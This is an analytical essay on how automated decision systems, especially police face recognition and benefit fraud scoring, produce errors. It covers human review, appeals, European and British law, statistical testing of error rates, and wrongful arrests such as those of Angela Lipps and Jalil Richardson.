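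A program's mistakes also repeat. Someone who gets a harsh magistrate in Harris County may get a lenient one next time, whereas a model gives the same answer to the same record every time. If many institutions use the same model, it can shut a person out of all of them. But repeated mistakes are easier to find and correct. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that identical decisions across thousands of cases create patterns people can check. Michigan could have removed thousands of false discrepancies by changing one rule about how it averaged wages, while Harris County has no single rule to change because each magistrate follows a different one.

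### A reviewer for 10,940 flags

Agencies often answer these worries by promising that a person will review every flag. In the million-person example, the system flagged 9,990 innocent people and 950 guilty ones. Suppose a reviewer makes up their own mind about each flag, correctly clearing 90% of the innocent people and wrongly clearing 10% of the guilty ones. That leaves 999 innocent people and 855 guilty ones, so 46% of those still flagged are guilty.

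Now suppose the reviewer accepts the system's answer without checking it in half the cases and judges the other half independently. Of the 9,990 innocent people, 4,995 stay flagged because the reviewer deferred, and about 500 more because the reviewer made a mistake. The table shows the results at different levels of deference.

| How often the reviewer defers | Innocent people still flagged | Guilty people still flagged | Share who are guilty |
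|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 999 | 855 | 46% |
| One time in ten | 1,898 | 865 | 31% |
| Half the time | 5,495 | 903 | 14% |
| Always | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |

A reviewer who defers to the system just one time in ten nearly doubles the number of innocent people who stay flagged, because the system produces so many false flags.

In the earlier version of this example, raising the threshold also left 999 innocent people flagged, along with 811 guilty ones. The fully independent reviewer does slightly better but must do 10,940 reviews. The reviewer who defers half the time leaves 4,496 more innocent people flagged than the higher threshold does, and catches only about 92 more guilty ones. The agency would do better to raise the threshold, which also saves the reviewer's salary, unless missing a guilty person is about 49 times as bad as flagging an innocent one.

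Even the independent reviewer leaves a group in which most people are innocent, which can't justify a penalty.

### How good are real reviewers?

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software produced a list of similar faces, and participants had to decide whether the applicant was among them. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners had an error rate 20 percentage points lower.

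Dillon's complaint reports an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on such tasks. If the reviewer in the million-person example never deferred to the software but misjudged 30% of the innocent people flagged and 30% of the guilty ones, 2,997 innocent people and 665 guilty ones would stay flagged. Only 18% of the people still flagged would be guilty.

Human reviewers can also defer too much to a system. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes a flight simulation in which some volunteers monitored instruments with help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed, they did worse than volunteers who had no computer. They missed events the computer hadn't flagged, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

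People may be no more deferential to software than to other advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed a prediction from an algorithm no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because an innocent person also stays flagged when an official trusts a colleague's mistake.

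Reviewers do catch mistakes in some settings. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-abuse hotline where a software fault had caused the screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the details of the call and the family's records, which they could judge the score against.

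The Harris County study also suggests that people can correct a system when they learn something that isn't in its data. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions that no good model of that magistrate could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of the total. They read the records for a sample of these decisions. In every one, the data contained an error, left out charges in another county, or left out a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned.

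### When police treat a face match as grounds for arrest

Police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota. Her lawsuit, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), gives this account. A suspect had used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in West Fargo ran the picture on the card through face-matching software, which returned Lipps's social media photograph as a possible lead. A detective in neighboring Fargo then requested a warrant for her arrest without investigating properly. Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the banks' security footage.

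She spent about six months in jail. She was held for part of that time in Tennessee while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the face match may not explain her whole time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the theft charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee when the crimes occurred. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Fargo's police chief at the time had admitted errors in the investigation.

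Police in and around Jacksonville, Florida, have made several similar arrests. Jalil Richardson, who lives in North Carolina, spent 83 days in jail over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville. His wife told Action News Jax that officers had described him as an "85% match" (*Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*). His timecards showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away.

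The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office objected to blaming the software. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and pointed out that the victim had also picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. In Dillon's case too, a witness chose his picture after software had rated him a 93% match.

Dillon's complaint explains why a line-up is a poor check on a face match. The software searches a database for the person who most resembles the culprit, so if it returns an innocent man, he is likely to be a lookalike. Police then place his picture among photographs of people chosen because they resemble him, and these people will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well therefore has good reason to pick the innocent man. According to the complaint, this happened in more than half of the 15 known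 American cases in which a false face match led to a wrongful arrest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a face match makes a man 10% likely to be the culprit, and that a witness picks the real culprit out of a line-up 70% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, being picked raises the man's probability of guilt to 61%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 11%. An officer who doesn't know the difference will think the lookalike's guilt is well established.

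The match scores add to the false confidence. A score of 93% is the software's measure of how similar two pictures are, not a 93% chance that they show the same person.

The police force that arrested Dillon had a written policy that results from FACES were only leads. But the complaint alleges that the policy didn't explain what further evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant. Officers already had useful evidence, including a search of number-plate cameras that had not found Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime. Staff at a restaurant hundreds of miles from Dillon's home had also described the suspect as a regular customer. The complaint alleges that the lead officer left such facts out of the warrant application. A court has yet to decide the lawsuit's claims.

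Number-plate records, timecards and bank statements are better checks on a face match than a line-up because their accuracy doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a line-up. That rule is more useful than a general instruction to treat matches with caution because it requires another kind of evidence.

### What an appeal can undo

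In *Addington*, the Supreme Court accepted a lower standard of proof partly because doctors and relatives could get a wrong decision corrected. Kaplan's rule supports this reasoning. A false positive does less harm if someone can quickly undo it, so the threshold can be lower.

In the earlier example of a benefit advance, refusing an honest claimant did £1,710 of harm, three times the £570 lost by paying a fraudster, so the official had to be 75% sure of fraud before refusing. Suppose 80% of honest claimants who are refused appeal successfully and get their money within two days, which reduces the harm to each of them to £60. The average harm of a wrong refusal is then £390. If no fraudsters win appeals, the official needs to be only 41% sure of fraud before refusing.

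If only 10% of honest claimants who are refused win an appeal, the average harm is still £1,545 and the threshold is 73%. An agency therefore shouldn't lower its threshold just because it has an appeals process. It needs to know how many of the honest claimants it refuses go on to win an appeal, and how long they wait.

Some harms outlast a successful appeal. Richardson's family told reporters that they had lost their home and car and that he had lost his job. In another Jacksonville case, police wrongly arrested a father, whom reporters call Nick, in a sting operation against people seeking sex with children. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the lead officer relied on facial recognition instead of investigating fully. The charges were dropped, but the case cost him $45,000 and a court separated him from his daughter. *How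 AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the case removed from official records, but a police report remained.

People also need grounds for an appeal. Stewart distinguishes explaining a decision from letting someone contest it. A loan applicant who hears that her credit history is too short knows why the bank refused her, but not whether the bank's record of her history was accurate or whether it treated similar applicants the same way.

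Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who got at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none won 1 of 11. He warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers may rarely take on secretive opponents, and may be better at getting evidence when the case is strong anyway. Eleven cases is also a very small sample. The figures don't show that most people who now lose would win if they had access, although it is hard to see how anyone could disprove a score without knowing what went into it.

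He proposes letting people test the system with changed information. A claimant who suspects that an old address caused a fraud flag could submit the same record with the new address and see whether the flag disappears. The company wouldn't have to reveal how its model works. This could suit loans and benefits, but it also lets fraudsters practice, so an agency might allow tests only through an approved representative. Such tests would help less with a face match. Someone in Dillon's position needs to see the picture police searched with, the other faces on the list and the evidence that pointed to someone else.

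### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

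Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Under this ruling, the test is how much the score influenced the outcome, so having a person sign off at the end isn't enough to avoid Article 22.

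The GDPR doesn't apply to criminal investigations, but in 2022 the court set a separate condition for screening air passengers' records. As Wernick and colleagues explain, a person must check every automated hit before authorities act on it. The checking unit must not pass on a hit without reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, or if it has reason to think the result is discriminatory. The court also generally ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human involvement.

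Wernick and colleagues call these safeguards a "legal fiction", because the court assumed that human checks would work and ignored how rare terrorists are. Reviewers who rejected 90% of the estimated 500,000 false hits a year would still forward 50,000 innocent passengers. If they deferred to the system half the time and rejected 90% of the remaining false hits, they would forward 275,000.

That criticism is a little too strong. A reviewer who required reasonable suspicion about each passenger might reject nearly every false hit, since a hit alone would seldom be enough. But outsiders can't tell whether reviewers do this. The court didn't define a correct hit, and Finnish law, for example, keeps secret how the software works, so a passenger whom police keep stopping can't find out why.

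The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision at all. He considers four possible reasons for one:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People might have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it.
- A machine's decision might be too poorly reasoned, or take too little account of the individual.
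- Machine decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. A human decision can also be much worse. In 2018, under public pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program for finding dangerous water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. This would constrain the Jacksonville police somewhat, because they would need to find out how often an "85% match" is the right person before relying on one. But a well-calibrated program can still be wrong about a particular person. Huq describes how an automated background check wrongly marked Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, as unfit for housing assistance. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Even if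 95% of that program's flags had been right, as it predicted, Taylor would still have needed the official to correct hers.

Huq also argues that people and machines are so entangled in these decisions that what matters is when people get involved. In Lipps's case, for example, an investigator ran the search and a detective asked for the warrant, so a rule against solely automated decisions might not have protected her. She needed someone to check where she had been on the days of the thefts before sending police to her home.

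## Who should set the permitted rate, and how can it be checked?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid value judgments, even when they are only testing a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

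Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough to give it to animals but not to children, and the scientist testing it may not know who will receive it. By this reasoning, an engineer who builds a fraud model should supply well-calibrated probabilities and let someone else set the threshold.

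That is good advice, but the engineer still has to make value judgments. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is right. Somebody has to decide when a fraud model has been tested enough, and whether to label an unanswered letter as fraud in its training data. In Michigan, that kind of decision did more harm than any numerical threshold.

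### Who is well placed to choose?

| Who might decide | What they know best | Whom they answer to | Their interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and vendors | How errors change with the threshold | Customers and shareholders | Sales |
| The agency using the system | What follows a flag, and how many flags staff can check | Ministers or senior managers | Blame for anyone it misses |
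| The legislature | What voters will accept | Voters | Support from a majority who don't expect to be flagged |
| Courts | The law, and the facts of the case before them | Higher courts | Little |
| People the system may flag | What a wrong flag does to them | Nobody | Avoiding wrong flags, though they can be victims of crime too |

Vendors know the most about a system's errors but the least about the harm they cause, because one customer may only talk to the person flagged while another may prosecute. The agency using the system knows what it will do with a flag, but it has a conflict of interest. For example, Wilding and Boffey revealed that police lobbied against a higher threshold for database searches. A police force notices every lead it loses, but a stranger whose face appears in the results may never find out.

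Legislatures have the best claim to settle how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, since reasonable people disagree and somebody has to decide for everyone. But they are badly placed to choose the threshold itself. London's Metropolitan Police raised the threshold on its live cameras twice in July 2024, from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. If Parliament had written 0.60 into law, the force would have needed new legislation to reduce its false alerts, and the number would have become meaningless once the force bought different software. A law could instead limit how many innocent people the police may stop for every 100,000 they scan, or set how sure an official must be before taking each kind of action.

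People who may be flagged have no formal role in most of these decisions, but they can describe harms that officials would otherwise have to guess at. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,920 adults and separate discussions with under-represented groups.

It is probably best to divide the job. The legislature would set error limits for each consequence of a flag, after hearing from the people at risk. The vendor would supply error rates at several thresholds, and the agency would choose a threshold that met the limits and publish its reasons. Someone independent of the vendor and the agency would check the results, and courts would enforce the limits. This would fail if the legislature set a limit as loose as the 1 in 1,000 for live cameras, but voters could at least see who had chosen it.

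### What the courts left open

In February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on a police watchlist for breaching bail, after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. The force settled Thompson's claim about the stop itself, and the case continued as a challenge to the policy the force had adopted in September 2024.

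The claimants lost in April 2026. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) had to decide whether the policy left officers so much freedom over whom to look for, and where, that their decisions could be arbitrary. The judges found that it did not, and stressed that a court "is not responsible for making political, social or economic choices" about how the police work, which Parliament and the common law leave to public authorities.

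The ruling therefore offers little guidance on error rates. Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the claimants didn't ask the court to decide whether the cameras were necessary, and barely pressed their concerns about discrimination. Nobody challenged the laboratory tests of the software's accuracy. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges refused to admit reports by a professor of operational research because his analysis of where the policy allowed cameras didn't help answer the legal question. Page notes that Thompson intends to appeal.

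An earlier case, brought by Ed Bridges against South Wales Police, came closer to addressing the threshold. The first court to hear it held that the law did not need to specify the software's "sensitivity settings". In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's policy unlawful, mainly because it had no clear rules about who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The court also found that the force had breached its equality duty by never properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. British police must therefore look for bias, but neither case requires them to justify the threshold they choose.

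Courts may also be reluctant to add up harms as Kaplan's rule requires. Holgate and Farbey recall that the Court of Appeal considered the effect on someone who merely walks past a camera negligible, and held that it did not become more serious because many others were affected. That may be right when the scan data is deleted immediately, but it would be a poor way to assess wrongful stops, since a policy that leads to 500 of them is worse than one that leads to five.

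### New rules in Britain and Europe

On 4 November 2026, the British government announced plans to regulate police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police will have to follow a legal code of practice and use only systems that have passed independent tests for bias. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government also wants systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review. The announcement sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify who will choose thresholds.

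William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how national standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He had already seen police forces use live cameras in different ways. An injunction is useful only if the watchdog has a standard to hold a force to and the power to obtain the evidence. The ICO, for example, went more than a year without hearing about the bias in database searches.

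The European Union's AI Act goes further on disclosure. It classes many systems used in policing, public benefits and education as high-risk, and requires them to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level, and the measures used to calculate it, in the instructions for use, and must keep monitoring the system's performance after selling it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for these systems. Public authorities that already have such a system by then get until August 2030 to comply.

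The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate or which measures a provider must report. A provider might declare 99% overall accuracy, which in the million-person example was worse than flagging nobody. The instructions go to the agency that buys the system, so the people the system flags may never see them. The declared figure describes the provider's own tests, so the agency still has to find out whether it holds for the agency's own cases.

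### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a system passes a test without making any mistakes. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

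Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no mistakes in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making none. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that an error rate is under 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one mistake. A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. A clean result is very weak evidence if the agency repeated the test until it got one.

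The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.90 without a false positive, so the rule of three puts the false positive rate below 3 ÷ 3,914, or about 0.08%.

Even that is optimistic, because the searches were not independent. They used photographs of only 401 people, so each person appeared in about ten searches, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably do so in the next. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found a false-positive rate of 2.7%, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 0.5 percentage points. If the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.26 points. An error of 0.5 points is what roughly 1,050 independent searches would give. If the same holds at 0.90, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If all the searches for each person would succeed or fail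 together, the limit would be 3 ÷ 401, or 0.75%.

The evidence is even weaker for particular groups. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, the group with the most false positives at lower thresholds. They account for roughly 590 of the searches. Even if those searches were independent, the absence of false positives among them shows only that the rate for Black women is below about 0.5%.

The size of the database matters more than any of this, since the test used about 180,000 photographs and police search more than 19 million. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a lower figure of 16.5 million records, still about 90 times as many as in the test. In an earlier laboratory test of the Metropolitan Police's live software, the false-positive rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 6,000, when the watchlist grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. If database searches behave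 the same way, a rate of 0.08% in the test would mean about 8% in real use.

The real rate may be far lower than 8%, but a test this small can't rule out a rate that high. The obvious remedy is to test the software on a copy of the full database, with pictures like those police use.

A test can show that any difference between groups is probably smaller than a certain amount, which depends on how many people from each group took part. It can't prove that there is no bias at all, although the Home Office describes the replacement software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office should publish that amount and the number of people tested from each group alongside the result.

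### Mistakes that nobody sees

Researchers know the right answer to every search in a laboratory test, but once a system is in use, the decisions based on its results often prevent anyone from learning whether it was right.

Suppose a risk tool flags 1,000 defendants as dangerous. Judges detain 800 of them and release 200, of whom 60 commit another crime. Nobody can observe what the 800 would have done if released, so the tool could have been correct for as few as 60 of the 1,000 people (6%), if none of the 800 would have offended, or as many as 860 (86%), if all of them would have. The 30% rate among those released probably doesn't apply to all 1,000, because judges presumably released the people who seemed safest.

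Researchers can narrow this range by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases more or less at random and one judge releases more of the flagged defendants than another, researchers can learn from the additional people released how some of those detained by the stricter judge would have behaved. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues used this approach to study New York bail decisions. Researchers can't use it to learn about defendants whom every judge detains.

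An agency can learn about people it never flagged by checking some of them at random, as DWP does. But when guilt is rare, this takes a lot of checks. In the million-person example, the system passed 989,060 people, 50 of whom were guilty. The agency would have to check nearly 20,000 of them, on average, to find one guilty person. If it checked 300 and found nobody guilty, it could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than 1% of those it passed were guilty, which could mean almost 10,000 people.

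Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that police using live cameras routinely delete watchlists after each operation, so nobody can check independently whether the cameras missed anyone. Deletion also protects the public, and the Court of Appeal considered it "crucial" that South Wales Police immediately deleted the data of everyone who didn't match. A force can measure misses without keeping that data by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras in ordinary clothes, at different times of day and in crowds.

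Test results also go out of date when the population being searched changes. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found false positives in 5.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29, but in 0.1% of searches for people aged 42 and over. A police force that searched equally often for both age groups would have a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. If it began an operation against street robbery and four-fifths of its searches were for the younger group, the rate would rise to 4.2% with the same software and threshold. Agencies therefore need to repeat their tests regularly, and whenever they start using a system for something new.

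### Which total to divide by

From January to early September 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts, or about one in 48, were false. Both figures are correct and come from a note that Holgate and Farbey requested from the force's lawyers. Together they imply about one alert for every 700 faces.

A passer-by needs the first figure, and an officer about to stop someone needs the second. For 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* compares false alerts only with the number of faces scanned, and adds that none led to an arrest. But people can be harmed without being arrested. According to the judgment, the force had 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, and all but four led to some contact with the person.

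The force also had a run of 453 alerts in late 2024 with no false ones. By the rule of three, up to about 0.7% of alerts might still have been false in the long run. The same run would have looked much more impressive if the force had divided by the number of faces scanned instead of the number of alerts.

The cameras look bad when positive identifications are instead divided by the number of people on the watchlist. Oswald and colleagues cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that this figure averaged 0.06%. Most people on the watchlist were probably nowhere near the cameras, so the cameras didn't necessarily miss the other 99.94%. But the low figure raises the question of whether officers could have found more wanted people by spending their time differently.

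An agency could avoid most of these arguments by publishing the counts themselves. For live cameras, these would be the numbers of faces scanned, alerts, false alerts, stops and arrests, along with the threshold and the length of the watchlist. Anyone could then calculate the rate that matters to them.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

A method called conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate even if the model behind it is poor. In a simple version, a benefits agency collects the fraud scores of 999 claimants it knows to be honest. It flags a new claimant only if no more than nine of the 999 have a score at least as high. If the new claimant is also honest and comes from the same population, they are equally likely to occupy any place in a ranking of all 1,000 people. Their chance of being in the top ten, and so of being flagged, is at most 1%.

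The guarantee does not depend on scores following a bell curve. It holds even for a poor model, though such a model catches fewer of the guilty. Other versions give each person a set of possible answers, such as "honest", "fraudulent" or both, and guarantee that the set will contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. "Both" means that the system could not rule out either one.

But the 1% is an average over all the groups of 999 people that the agency might have collected. If its group has unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and the system will flag more than 1% of honest claimants. About one agency in 20 that used this method would have a true rate above roughly 1.6%. An agency that wants more assurance needs a larger group or a safety margin. The guarantee no longer holds if claimants change after the agency collects its scores.

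It also limits only the false-positive rate, so in the million-person example it would still permit 9,990 false flags.

Honest claimants also don't all face the same 1% risk. If 90% of them have a 0.5% chance of being flagged and the other 10% have a 5.5% chance, the average is exactly 1%. The agency can fix this for groups it can identify, by collecting a separate set of scores for each group, but it can't fix it for every individual. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues showed in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a chosen error rate for every exact combination of characteristics and still give useful answers.

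The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but the similarity scores between them were as high as those between two pictures of the same person. The laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of its false-positive figures. That is reasonable when measuring how the software performs on most people, but it means the published rate doesn't apply to someone whose twin is in the database.

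Thompson has a similar problem. One false alert per 33,435 faces is an average over people who mostly don't resemble anyone on the watchlist, and his risk is much higher whenever his brother is on it. Lowering the average might not help him much, but a note beside his brother's picture warning officers that the two men look alike probably would.
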